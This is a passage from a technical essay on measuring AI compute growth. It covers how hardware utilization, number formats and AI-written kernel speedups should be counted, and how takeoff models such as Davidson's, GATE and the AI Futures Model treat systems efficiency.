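Compute doubles, from 0.6 to 1.2. An estimate can attribute the whole 2× to the chips, because utilization ended where it began. It can also split the gain into 1.33× from the chips as they first ran and 1.5× from the systems work that restored utilization, which again multiply to 2×. Double counting occurs when an estimate credits the chips with the full 2× and the systems work with another 1.5×, for a total of 3×.

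The total is wrong because it includes the recovery but not the earlier loss. A list of an engineering team's achievements will contain the 1.5× speedup, but probably not the fall from 60% to 40%, a factor of 0.67. If both are counted, they cancel. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's estimate of 4× a year includes such recoveries, since Amodei's "compute multipliers" include running a model more efficiently on its hardware.

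*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), from Huawei, reports a baseline MFU of 18.9% on about 4,000 Ascend chips and a final 30.0% on about 6,000. To raise utilization, Huawei's engineers split the traffic between experts into a part within each machine and a part between machines, overlapped both with computation, and moved experts between chips to even out the load. Training speed rose 2.4×, from 0.61 million to 1.46 million tokens per second. This is the product of 1.5× from more chips and 1.59× from higher utilization. The utilization gain is real and should be counted once. Treating the full 2.4× as compute growth and then multiplying by 1.59× for software progress counts it twice and gives 3.8×.

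### Observed change and counterfactual contribution

The opposite error is to conclude that systems work contributed nothing because utilization did not change. In Byrnes's example, utilization is 60% in both years, but without the repair the developer would have had 0.8 units of compute instead of 1.2. If the developer had bought only a quarter more chips, the unrepaired cluster would have delivered 0.5 units, less than the old cluster did.

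The observed change in utilization, here 1×, measures how much of the growth in compute came from using hardware more fully than before. It is the right figure for splitting past growth into parts and extrapolating those parts. The counterfactual contribution, here 1.5×, measures how much compute the developer would have lost if nobody had done the work. It is the right figure for deciding how many systems engineers to employ or estimating the value of an AI that writes kernels.

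A counterfactual figure depends on the assumed alternative. A developer whose large cluster ran at 40% utilization might have split it in half and trained two models at 60% each. The repair would then have made one larger run possible without adding to total compute.

Counterfactual contributions also can't be multiplied across years the way observed changes can. FlashAttention-2 was about twice as fast as its predecessor on the A100, and FlashAttention-3 was up to twice as fast as FlashAttention-2 on the H100. Multiplying the two speedups gives 4×, but the highest share of peak throughput reached rose only from 40% to 75%, or 1.9×, because much of FlashAttention-3's speedup made up for a drop in that share on the H100. An analyst who extrapolated the 4× would forecast exponential growth in a share that cannot exceed 100%.

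### When a new chip brings a new number format

In Byrnes's other example, a developer upgrades to chips that support a more compact number format, and its staff work out how to train in that format without losing much quality. The cost of training falls by a factor of 1.3. The staff may count this as their own software progress, while an outsider sees chips with more peak FLOP/s per dollar.

Suppose the new chip costs the same as the old one and is equally fast in BF16, but has an 8-bit mode with twice the peak. With the BF16 peak as the yardstick, hardware-time stays the same and utilization rises from 40% to 52%. With the 8-bit peak, hardware-time doubles and utilization falls to 26%. Either way the gain is 1.3×. Three mistakes are possible:

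- counting 2× for the chip and 1.3× for the software, which gives 2.6×;
- counting the 1.3× saving once under hardware and once under software, which gives 1.69×;
- keeping the BF16 peak and assuming that utilization is still 40%, which gives no gain at all.

A counterfactual comparison does not settle whether the chip or the staff deserves the credit. The 1.3× gain would disappear if either were missing, so each has a counterfactual contribution of 1.3×.

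Even measured hardware growth depends on the number format. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) lists the same BF16 and FP8 peaks for the B200 and B300, but an FP4 peak of 9,000 trillion FLOP/s for the B200 and 13,500 trillion for the B300. Replacing B200s with B300s therefore adds 50% to hardware-time if it is counted at the FP4 peak, and nothing if it is counted at the BF16 or FP8 peak.

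The maximum possible utilization can also change with the number format. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) divides the speed of FP4 training by a BF16 peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s, and notes that the result can exceed 100%. At the paper's 57.9 billion FLOP per token, this happens above roughly 43,000 tokens per second per GPU. A B300's FP4 peak is six times its BF16 peak, so the theoretical limit of this "BF16 MFU" is 600%. A rise in this figure over time may therefore reflect new formats more than better use of the chips.

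### Keeping consistent books

An analyst can avoid these errors by choosing one unit for the resource and putting every other factor into the efficiency term. Suppose that in one year a developer's spending grows by 1.5×, peak speed per dollar by 1.3×, utilization by 1.1×, and algorithmic efficiency by 2×. Effective compute then grows by 1.5 × 1.3 × 1.1 × 2, or 4.29×. The table shows the product of each resource measure and each efficiency term.

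| Growth of the resource | × A (2×) | × A × U (2.2×) | × A × U × peak speed per dollar (2.86×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP performed (2.145×) | **4.29×** | 4.72× | 6.13× |
| Hardware-time (1.95×) | 3.90× | **4.29×** | 5.58× |
| Dollars (1.5×) | 3.00× | 3.30× | **4.29×** |

Only the bold combinations are right. Those above the diagonal count something twice, and those below it leave something out.

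If the unit is FLOP, the efficiency term must include only reductions in the operations needed, because the FLOP count already reflects kernel improvements. If the unit is hardware-time, the term must also include utilization, including time lost to crashes if H covers the whole rental period. Plain chip-hours don't reflect the faster speed of newer chips, so estimates that use them must also include growth in peak speed per chip. If the unit is dollars, the term includes all of this plus changes in hardware prices, and it is multiplied only by spending.

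H and U must be based on the peak for the same number format, as in the 8-bit example, and the utilization figure should be MFU, not HFU. PaLM's HFU was 57.8% and its MFU 46.2%, according to *MLSYSIM* (2026), so using HFU would overstate performed compute by 25%. An analyst who used HFU for old models and MFU for new ones would see a false drop in utilization. To avoid this, Google multiplied older benchmark figures for Megatron, NVIDIA's training software, by 0.75 to remove the extra third that full recomputation adds.

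Legal thresholds set in FLOP count operations, so they don't account for utilization. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. On 10,000 H100s, a developer reaches that amount in about 29 days at 40% utilization and in 23 days at 50%, but the model's legal status is the same. US export controls on chips use peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in the format. This makes different formats more comparable, but it also leaves out utilization, so better kernels let a company train larger models on chips it may legally buy.

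## How much of a kernel speedup reaches a whole training run or computing fleet?

A faster kernel shortens a training run only in proportion to the time the run spent in that kernel. In the best-documented case, Google sped up a kernel by 23% and cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. Automated optimizers, AI systems that write and test kernels, now have reported average speedups of two to four times, but an analyst can't enter such figures in a model as growth in utilization (U). Amazon reported a speedup of 4.40 times in November 2026, and multiplying a developer's 40% utilization by that figure would give 176%, which is above the possible maximum of 100%.

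### Amdahl's law

When a share f of the running time speeds up k times, that part takes f/k of the old total and the rest still takes 1 − f. Therefore

speedup of the whole = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/k)

Amdahl's law gives the effect of a kernel speedup on the whole training run. If a kernel takes 20% of a training step and becomes twice as fast, the step takes 90% of its old time (0.8 + 0.1), and training runs 1.11 times as fast. Even if the kernel took no time, training would run only 1.25 times as fast, because the other 80% of the step remains.

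The table applies the law to the speedups of three AI optimizers: 1.23× for Google's AlphaEvolve, 2.32× for Google's MaxKernel and 4.40× for Amazon's CompoundingKernel.

| Share of running time (f) | k = 1.23 | k = 2.32 | k = 4.40 | Kernel takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.01× | 1.03× | 1.04× | 1.05× |
| 20% | 1.04× | 1.13× | 1.18× | 1.25× |
| 60% | 1.13× | 1.52× | 1.86× | 2.50× |

Each time the same kernel doubles in speed, the whole program gains less. If the kernel initially takes 20% of the runtime, three doublings make the program run 1.11, then 1.18, then 1.21 times as fast as at the start.

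The share f should include only time during which the rest of the program waits for the kernel. Chips often compute and exchange data at the same time. If the exchange takes longer than the computation, a faster compute kernel saves no time.

### AlphaEvolve

In AlphaEvolve, Gemini models propose changes to a program, automated tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into blocks, which produced the 23% and 1% gains. The 23% is an average over matrix sizes that Google's engineers use, measured against block sizes chosen by a rule that experts had designed, so it is a gain over tuned production code.

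These two figures reveal the kernel's share of training time:

f = 0.01 ÷ (1 − 1/1.23) = 5.3%

If "23%" means that the kernel's running time fell by 23%, f is 4.3%. Rounding matters more, because any true saving from 0.5% to 1.5% would round to 1%, so f could be between about 2% and 8%. This is a small share of training time for a matrix multiplication kernel, so Gemini's training presumably does most of its multiplications in other kernels. If f is 5.3%, even a kernel that took no time would have made training only 1.06 times as fast. The actual improvement multiplies U by 1 ÷ 0.99, or 1.01, which would raise a utilization of 40% to 40.4%.

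AlphaEvolve also improved how Google assigns jobs to machines in its data centers. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job, even if some of its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve's formula ranks the available machines by how well a job fits their free processors and memory. After deploying the formula, Google found that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the compute across its worldwide fleet.

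An analyst shouldn't add the 0.7% to the 1%. The scheduling formula behind the 0.7% balances ordinary processors (CPUs) against memory across all of Google's computing, so the figure doesn't show how much AI chip time the formula freed. Better scheduling also leaves the utilization of a given training run unchanged. The gain counts toward hardware-time (H) if H covers only the machines a job receives, and toward utilization (U) if H covers every machine the company owns.

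AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention by up to 32.5% in a model that Google serves on GPUs. Google didn't report a speedup for the whole model, so f can't be inferred.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a May update, describes new uses of the system in chip design, caching and databases, but gives no new figure for Gemini's training time or Google's fleet. A Google Cloud page offering the system to businesses repeats the same 23%, 1% and 0.7%. The update reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest Transformers while improving the model's quality. A faster kernel leaves a model's quality unchanged, so the changes probably went beyond kernels, and the doubling may belong partly in algorithmic efficiency (A).

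### Why reference code is a weak baseline

Most optimizers report headline speedups over reference code, which is written to define the correct answer. Such code often runs each operation separately and writes every intermediate result to memory. Engineers and compilers have already removed much of this waste from production programs, so part of the reported speedup comes from repeating their work. In extreme cases, the baseline makes the speedup meaningless. For example, *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists gains of about 8,700× to 21,000× over a PyTorch reference.

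*MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that writes kernels for Google's TPUs against both baselines. It reports a geometric mean speedup over reference code of 2.32× on eight production kernels, compared with 2.02× for kernels written by human experts. The gain over the experts is therefore 2.32 ÷ 2.02, or 1.15×. The paper's detailed results imply different averages, 2.69× for the system and 2.43× for the experts, but a similar ratio, 1.11×.

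If these kernels took 20% of a program's running time, the 2.32× speedup would suggest a 13% gain in the program's overall speed. If the program already used the experts' kernels, the gain would be 2.7%.

The speedups behind this average also vary widely between kernels. On paged attention, which chatbots use when generating text, MaxKernel reached 6.74× and the experts 2.41×. On a variant for texts of unequal length, the experts reached 4.65× and MaxKernel 1.42×. A developer can keep the faster kernel in each case, which raises the average gain over the experts' kernels to about 1.3×. On plain matrix multiplication, MaxKernel and the experts both gained only 3% over Google's compiler.

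*CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger baseline than most: PyTorch code that NVIDIA had optimized. It reports a geometric mean speedup of 4.40× over that code on 209 problems from an NVIDIA benchmark. The speedup was 4.04× on single operations and 9.19× on low-precision ones, many of which don't yet have library kernels that use the newest features of Blackwell chips.

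Shortly before the final results, the same system's kernels averaged a 4.47× speedup on NVIDIA's test site but 11.2× in Amazon's tests. Qu and colleagues attribute the gap to Amazon's higher clock speed, which added a factor of 1.19, and its baseline, the standard PyTorch compiler, which was 2.11 times slower than NVIDIA's baseline. Multiplying 4.47 by 1.19 and 2.11 gives 11.2. Neither speedup measures the gain over the kernels a frontier laboratory already uses.

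### From kernels to whole models

*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) measured f, the share of running time open to improvement, for seven workloads on A100s. It treated library kernels for matrix multiplication and attention as already optimal, and counted smaller operations such as normalization as open to improvement. These smaller operations took 8.9–16.8% of the running time in language models, with the lowest share in the largest model. In a recommender model, the kind that selects ads or posts, they took 42% in training and 58% in inference.

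The kernels that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote beat existing code on 22 of 56 test problems, with a median speedup of 1.235×. Applied to the language models, those results give a saving of 0.7–1.3% of running time. (The paper's table lists 1.3–2.5%, but those values match the higher success rate and speedup that Agarwal and colleagues measured on recommender kernels.)

This estimate may be too low for better optimizers, because matrix multiplication and attention can also be made faster, and AlphaEvolve sped up both. In the one language-model training workload that Agarwal and colleagues profiled, these operations took 64% of the time and the smaller ones took 16%. Making the large operations 1.05 times as fast would save as much time as making all the smaller ones 1.235 times as fast.

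In serving, speeding up attention offers the largest gain. In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) measured how much time operations took on clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators. The main attention operation took 36% of the time among the 30 operations in their benchmark, so a kernel 1.5 times as fast would speed up the whole set by about 1.14×. A common normalization step took 2.5%, and removing it entirely would give less than 1.03×. None of the six general coding agents they tested matched the production kernels, but a specialized agent beat hand-tuned kernels on two attention operations.

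Speedups on single kernels often disappear when the kernels are combined in a complete model. In *FastKernels*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) had five AI agents rewrite the kernels of 11 models, and compared the new kernels with those that production software uses. Four of the agents achieved average speedups of 1.6–6.6× on individual pieces of the models. In complete models, the average speedup was at most 1.25×, and language models stayed within 6% of their original speed.

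Only 22 of 110 attempts to install an agent's kernels in a model worked without repairs. Most failures with a known cause came from conflicts with the compiler or from input sizes the kernel tests had not included. Even the 1.25× is somewhat favorable, because it leaves out models that still didn't work after Oliaro and colleagues removed the faulty kernels.

### Savings that companies have disclosed

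Few companies publish savings for a whole training run, and even fewer publish them for a whole fleet. Google's figures, 1% of training time and 0.7% of fleet compute, remain the clearest public ones for AI-written optimizations at a frontier laboratory. AI systems' gains on the NanoGPT speedrun have also been small, mostly 1–3% each.

The larger disclosures from 2026 mainly concern recommender models. Meta (2026) reports that KernelEvolve, its kernel-writing agent, raised one advertising model's inference throughput by over 60% and another's training throughput by over 25%. The 60% gain was over code that already used PyTorch's compiler and chipmakers' libraries, according to sysdesign-wiki, a secondary source. By contrast, *KernelEvolve* (2025), the paper on the system, reports a headline speedup of up to 17× over PyTorch baselines.

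According to PyTorch, custom kernels at Meta also raised the training throughput of a complete recommender model by over 30%. These gains are consistent with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that a large share of the time in recommenders is open to improvement. A 25% gain in training throughput requires a 20% cut in running time. In their language-model training workload, the smaller operations took 16% of the time, so even eliminating them would not produce that gain.

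Meta says it doubled the training efficiency of its main advertising model in 12 months, to an MFU of 20–25%, while the training compute grew fourfold. This measures U directly for a large model, but the gain combines kernel improvements with changes to number formats, parallelization, networking and memory, so it doesn't show how much the kernels contributed.

A large speedup on one model may free only a small share of a fleet's accelerator time. KernelEvolve's developers report that Meta has more than 1,500 ranking models. If one model used 2% of a company's accelerator time, a 60% increase in its throughput would free 37.5% of the model's time, or 0.75% of the company's total.

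### Converting a speedup into a factor on U

An analyst can convert a reported kernel speedup in these steps:

1. Find the speedup over the code that the workload now runs. If the report gives only a speedup over reference code, divide it by the speedup that the current kernel achieves over the same reference.
2. Check that the new kernel gives correct results with the same number format, chip and matrix sizes. Agarwal and colleagues found that a popular benchmark accepted all-zero output on 4 of 60 problems, and it credited one kernel with 283× although that kernel had written only 0.3% of its output.
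3. Measure each kernel's share of the workload's running time, counting only time that the program spends waiting for it. Shares from serving don't apply to training.
4. Set k to 1 for every kernel that is slower than the current one or fails in the complete program.
5. Add up the savings from all the kernels, f × (1 − 1/k) for each. The factor on U is 1 ÷ (1 − total saving).
6. Match the hours that U covers. If they include crashes and restarts, multiply the saving by the share of time spent in training steps. For a fleet, multiply it by the workload's share of accelerator time.

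If the new kernels reduce the number of operations the model needs, part of the gain belongs in A. If they change the number format, U and H must still use the same peak. Timing the whole program before and after the change is better than this calculation because it includes any delays the kernels cause elsewhere.

Suppose an optimizer has a reported speedup of 2.32× over reference code for kernels that take 20% of a training step, and the current kernels already achieve 2.02×. The speedup over the current kernels is then 2.32/2.02, or 1.15×. If the new kernels for half of that time fail in the complete program, f, the share of step time that speeds up, falls to 10%. The saving is 0.10 × (1 − 1/1.15), or 1.3% of step time, so utilization U rises by a factor of 1.013, for example from 40% to 40.5%.

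If training steps fill only 77% of the rental period, as in Reflection's Beam run, the saving over the whole period is 1.0%. If the run uses 30% of the company's accelerator time, the saving for the fleet is 0.3%.

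## Where do takeoff models put systems efficiency?

Most takeoff models have no separate term for utilization. Some authors define software (S) too narrowly to include faster kernels, while others define it so broadly that it must include them. But nearly all take the growth rate of software from studies that count operations, which leave out kernel improvements. Past utilization gains are therefore counted in the growth of compute, which several models hold fixed or take from an outside forecast.

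### The shared equation

Most of these models use some version of one equation for how research improves software. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper by Davidson and Houlden, gives it in this form:

dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

The left side of the first line is the speed at which software improves. The other symbols are:

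- R, the research input, which combines labor (L) with experiment compute (C, which here leaves out final training runs);
- α, the weight of labor relative to compute;
- λ, the diminishing returns to adding more research input at once, since researchers who work in parallel get in each other's way;
- β, how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better;
- a, a constant that fits the equation to the starting rate of progress.

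Davidson and Houlden's median estimates correspond to α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25. With these values, doubling the labor makes software grow 2^0.3, or 1.23, times as fast. Doubling the software level slows growth by a factor of 2^0.25, or 1.19, because the easier improvements are gone. Once AI does all the research, labor rises in proportion to software, so each doubling of software has both effects and the next doubling takes about 3% less time. Progress accelerates whenever λα is larger than β. The ratio λα ÷ β is r, the returns to software R&D, which is 1.2 here.

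Whether a faster kernel raises C or S in the equation depends on how each author defines and measures the two terms. If C means chips, a kernel that gets more experiments out of the same chips has to count as an increase in S, but if C means FLOP performed, the kernel raises C and leaves S unchanged.

### Software as effective FLOP per FLOP

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, divides effective compute into three factors:

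effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

In Davidson's takeoff model, software progress means better ideas and algorithms for training AI. Davidson measures software in effective FLOP per actual FLOP, and estimated that it was doubling about once a year. This is algorithmic efficiency, A, so it excludes kernel improvements. Those could only affect FLOP per dollar, which Davidson describes as the quality of AI hardware. Kernel gains would count as hardware progress if that factor uses the FLOP a training run performs, but wouldn't be counted at all if it uses peak FLOP. Davidson's short summary of the model doesn't mention utilization, so either interpretation is possible.

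A rough calculation shows how much the omission could matter. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) more effective compute than AI able to do 20% of them. In a simple version of the model, where AI doesn't speed up research, effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, so the transition takes 8 years. Raising utilization from 40% to a practical ceiling of 85% would supply 0.33 of those four orders of magnitude and shorten the transition to about 7.3 years. In the full model, where AI also speeds up software and hardware research, the median transition takes 3 years.

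The gap is easier to see in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the whole economy. The software term is again effective FLOP per FLOP, which Epoch AI supports with the operation-based studies by Hernandez and Brown, Erdil and Besiroglu, and Ho and colleagues. The compute term starts from the price of an H100, which is $30,000 for a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At that speed, each dollar buys about 10¹⁸ FLOP per year. At 40% utilization, it would buy 4 × 10¹⁷. GATE thus combines A with hardware-time, and its equations for AI development have no factor for utilization.

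If utilization stayed constant, leaving it out would not affect growth rates, but it could affect when automation happens, because the share of tasks that AI can do in *GATE* depends on the absolute level of effective compute. Using peak speed instead of 40% of peak overstates that level by 0.4 orders of magnitude. That error is small compared with Davidson's range of one to eight orders of magnitude for the distance between 20% and full automation.

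GATE also assumes that better software makes every existing chip more productive, while better hardware helps only chips bought afterwards. A new kernel is closer to software in this respect. Suppose 30% of a company's computing capacity is new this year, and a kernel makes training 10% faster. Effective compute rises by 10% if the modeller enters the kernel as software, but by 3% if the modeller enters it as an improvement in this year's hardware. The true gain can lie in between, because many kernels, such as FlashAttention-3, are written for a single generation of chips.

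GATE's research equation has the same form as Davidson and Houlden's, but it uses spending on software R&D instead of separate terms for labor and compute. It also slows growth as software approaches a maximum, with the growth rate halved at the halfway point on a log scale. The maximum applies to S as a whole, so a modeller who wanted to include utilization would have to give it a separate maximum, much closer to its current level.

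### Software as everything except hardware

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson ask whether progress could accelerate on a fixed amount of hardware once AI does all AI research. Their definition of software covers basically everything other than raw computer hardware, and their examples include "efficiency tweaks". They don't name kernels or utilization in it, but faster kernels clearly fit, so S means A × U.

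Eth and Davidson base their estimate of software progress on two figures. Ho and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, a gain of 2.8× per year. The cost of running equally good models has halved about every 3.6 months, or 10× per year, which reflects faster kernels but also cheaper chips and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson think the first figure is too slow, because it omits improvements in post-training, and the second too fast. They settle on about 6 months, or 4× per year, for both training and running models. This estimate gives some weight to systems gains in serving, but there is no way to tell how much.

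Davidson and Houlden define software as all sources of AI progress other than additional compute. As a simple test, they say software has doubled when a developer can run twice as many copies of its AI with the same compute. A kernel that doubles serving speed counts as a doubling if "the same compute" means the same chips, but not if it means the same number of FLOP. The first reading fits their scenario better, because they describe the scale of hardware as fixed. The paper never mentions kernels or utilization.

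Their data fit the second reading. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's estimate, based on counting operations, that training efficiency doubles every 8 or 9 months. They shorten the doubling time to 6 months to include post-training, and then to 3 months because of how they measure software. A developer can use a doubling of training efficiency to build a more capable AI, which they consider more valuable than twice as many copies of the old one. Neither adjustment accounts for running operations faster. Their estimate of r also starts from an operation-based study of image classifiers.

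Systems gains do appear in an appendix that considers only the cost of running AI. Davidson and Houlden list improvements there that the training studies miss, including quantization, which stores a trained model's numbers in fewer bits, and better caching of results. Because of these improvements, they raise their estimate of r for running AI from about 1 to between 1 and 2. The increase is a judgment rather than a measurement, and some of the improvements, such as removing parameters from a trained model, reduce the number of operations.

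Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent AI progress came from compute and half from software. Published figures for training compute already include utilization, so past kernel gains count toward the compute half. The simulation then holds compute fixed and projects software forward from its measured growth rate. New kernel gains would count as software by definition, but the starting rate leaves out past kernel gains.

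Experiment compute matters a great deal in this simulation. Davidson and Houlden consider AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Labor rises 900 times, but their formula makes software progress only 15 times as fast because experiment compute stays the same. They use a more cautious median of 8 times. The formula that gives 15 applies λ only to the number of copies, not to thinking speed or compute. Under it, doubling experiment compute would speed up progress by 1.41×, compared with 1.23× under the main equation. This difference would matter to anyone who entered kernel gains as extra experiment compute.

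### Research taste and experiments in the AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) lets compute keep growing and splits research into more parts. The forecasters who built it also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The model works as a loop:

1. Human programmers and AI agents together supply coding labor.
2. Coding labor and experiment compute determine experiment throughput, X, the rate at which a developer can run experiments.
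3. Throughput times research taste, T, gives research effort. Taste is the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, so it measures the value of each experiment.
4. Research effort improves software: dS/dt = S^(1−β) × T × X.
5. Software times training compute gives effective compute. More effective compute lets AI automate more coding and improves its taste, which leads back to the first step.

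The formula for throughput makes labor and experiment compute imperfect substitutes:

X = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × W^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, and W is coding labor raised to a power of about 0.5, so both have diminishing returns. The median estimate of ρ is −0.155. A negative ρ means that no amount of one input can fully make up for a shortage of the other. If K and W start equal and have equal weight, a hundredfold increase in coding labor raises W tenfold but raises throughput by a factor of only 2.9.

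The forecasters define effective compute as the training compute needed to match the frontier models of a given date using today's training process. Software therefore counts as training compute saved, or A. The December 2025 explanation of how the model works doesn't mention utilization. If kernel gains appear at all, they are in the compute supply, which the forecasters project separately and which AI researchers in the model cannot improve.

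This matters because AI Futures Project expects experiment compute to become the bottleneck, so that further improvements in coding automation help less and less. But very good AI programmers could make experiments run faster on existing chips. In the model, a kernel-writing AI adds to coding labor, W, but leaves experiment compute, K, unchanged. The software level, S, doesn't multiply K either, so even an algorithm that halves the FLOP needed for training does not directly reduce the compute that experiments need. AI Futures Project acknowledges that it also doesn't model a shift toward research that needs less compute.

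The fastest takeoffs in the model usually come from taste instead. If better taste improves software quickly enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research, progress can accelerate without more compute or better coding. This happened in 38% of the simulations with one forecaster's parameters. With that forecaster's median parameters, though, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if taste alone were improving.

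AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an earlier work by the same group, is the only one of these forecasts that treats utilization explicitly. It assumes an MFU of 40% for its FLOP figures. It projects that the leading company's compute will grow 3.4× a year through 2027, as world computing capacity grows 2.25× a year and the company's share of it grows 1.5× a year. Because MFU is held at 40%, all of that growth comes from hardware.

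The evidence for the software rate includes no estimate for kernels. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware progress* (2025), Lifland, one of the forecasters, mostly compared the training FLOP of models with similar performance. For instance, DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and outperformed it with about a sixth of the training compute, which Lifland takes to imply a gain of more than 2.8× a year. Such comparisons give about 4× a year, which Lifland raises to an overall estimate of 6.3× to include algorithms whose benefit grows with scale.

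Lifland also lists a price-based trend, in which the cost of reaching a fixed performance level fell 40-fold a year. Faster serving would contribute to that fall. But Lifland considers the trend a poor guide to training efficiency and attributes most of it to other causes, including distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) and overfitting to benchmarks.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to eight. Its author, Kwa, removes research taste and replaces the throughput formula with a simpler product:

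dS/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

Here f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated, and it rises with C × S, the effective compute of the best AI. Humans concentrate on the remaining tasks, so at f = 0.5 their labor counts double. The exponent ζ sets the returns to compute, and α and ζ need not add up to 1.

Kwa calls S an algorithmic efficiency multiplier and estimates that it grows 5× a year in January 2026, an educated guess based on other models and conversations. Kwa also assumes that training and inference become more efficient at the same rate, which doesn't fit much systems work well. For example, sharing keys and values between attention heads speeds up text generation a lot but training very little.

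### The August 2026 revision

In August 2026, AI Futures Project revised its takeoff model to simulate the leading company's training run explicitly. In the earlier version, better software improved the best AI at once, but now a developer has to train an AI to benefit from better software, which makes the predicted takeoff somewhat slower.

This delay doesn't apply to kernels. Engineers can install a faster kernel partway through a training run, as Reflection did with other systems fixes during its Beam run, and a faster serving kernel speeds up a model that already exists. Simply adding utilization to S would delay these gains in the model for no reason.

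In one variant of their model, Davidson and Houlden instead account for retraining by requiring training time to halve each time software progress doubles in speed, so some software progress goes toward shortening the runs. If software would otherwise have to double five times before progress doubled in speed, it now has to double six times. A kernel that halved training time could supply that extra doubling once, but not repeatedly, because utilization has a ceiling. The variant barely changes their results. The chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year is 57% with retraining and 56% without.

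The revision still defines software as training compute saved. Its website now shows a capability index by default instead of effective compute, partly because the forecasters doubt that a single training-compute number determines capability. The index rises by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, so this change doesn't make utilization count as software.

### How much the mismatch matters

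The mismatch probably makes little difference to the measured rate of recent software progress in training. Reported utilization has not clearly risen since 2022, so A and A × U have grown at nearly the same rate. But if systems efficiency grew 1.35× a year over some period, as in Epoch AI's older model, including it would shorten a software doubling time of 8 months to 6.2 months.

For future progress, the limits on software improvement matter more than its past rate. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI takes over AI research. Doubling utilization would add about 0.3 orders of magnitude. Counting utilization as part of software therefore hardly changes how far software can improve, although higher utilization could add a quick early gain.

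The error from omitting utilization also depends on how a model sets its capability targets. The AI Futures Model estimates the effective compute needed for full coding automation by extrapolating trends. At first it used the length of coding tasks AI can complete, and since August it has also used company revenue and the speedup AI gives programmers. Suppose effective compute grows 12× a year, including 1.2× from utilization, but a forecaster leaves out utilization and records 10×. If the trend reaches full coding automation in two years, the forecaster will conclude that it takes 100 times more effective compute instead of 144 times, but the predicted date will still be two years away. The omission would distort the date only if utilization stopped growing at its earlier rate. The errors don't cancel this way in Davidson's 2023 model or GATE, where the required compute doesn't come from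 such a trend.

The table compares where each model puts utilization. The last column refers to progress that AI researchers could make on the same chips.

| Model | Place of U by definition | Place of U by calibration | Can U improve with hardware fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | Outside software; possibly in FLOP per dollar | Outside software | No |
| GATE | In neither term; not mentioned in the equations | In neither term: compute at peak speed, software per FLOP | No |
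| Eth and Davidson | In software, as "efficiency tweaks" | Partly in software, through serving costs | Yes |
| Davidson and Houlden | In software, if "compute" means chips | In compute, apart from a rough allowance in an appendix | Yes by definition, but the main growth rate omits it |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Outside software; not mentioned | In compute, which the forecasters project separately | No |
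| METR's simplified version | Outside software; not mentioned | In compute; the software rate is a guess based on other models | No |
| AI Futures Model, August 2026 | Outside software | In compute; trend-based targets can hide the omission | No |

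## Does automated systems optimization multiply training compute, research compute or AI labour?

Automated systems optimization can multiply training compute, research compute and AI labour, but usually by different amounts, because a faster kernel helps only the programs that use it. An AI developer uses chips to train its final models, run experiments, run AI systems that do research, and serve customers. Faster training gives the next model a one-time improvement, whereas faster experiments and AI researchers that need less compute raise the rate at which software improves, so their effect accumulates.

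### A separate factor for each use

Each use of chips has its own hardware-time H and its own utilization U:

effective compute of the final run = A × U_train × H_train

experiment compute, C = U_exp × H_exp

AI labor = U_AI × H_AI ÷ c

Here c is the number of FLOP one AI researcher needs for a given amount of work. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) calculates AI labour similarly and adds human researchers to get total labour, L.

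Labor and experiment compute both enter the law of motion for software. With S standing for algorithmic efficiency alone,

growth rate of S = a × (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ ÷ S^β

If utilization in final training runs rises by a factor of u, effective compute rises by the same factor, once. If utilization in experiments rises by that factor, software grows u^((1−α)λ) times as fast. If the rise is in running AI researchers, software grows u^(αλ) times as fast, provided that AI does all the research.

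### Twenty percent more from every chip

Suppose new kernels get 20% more useful work from every chip, so the final training run has 1.2 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grows 10× a year, the developer would have reached that level without the kernels log 1.2 ÷ log 10 = 0.079 years later, or about a month. Later models also arrive about a month early, as long as the kernels still help on later chips.

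With α = 0.5 and λ = 1, labor and experiment compute matter equally and parallel research causes no waste. The developer's experiments get 20% more compute, so software improves 1.2^0.5 times as fast, or 9.5% faster.

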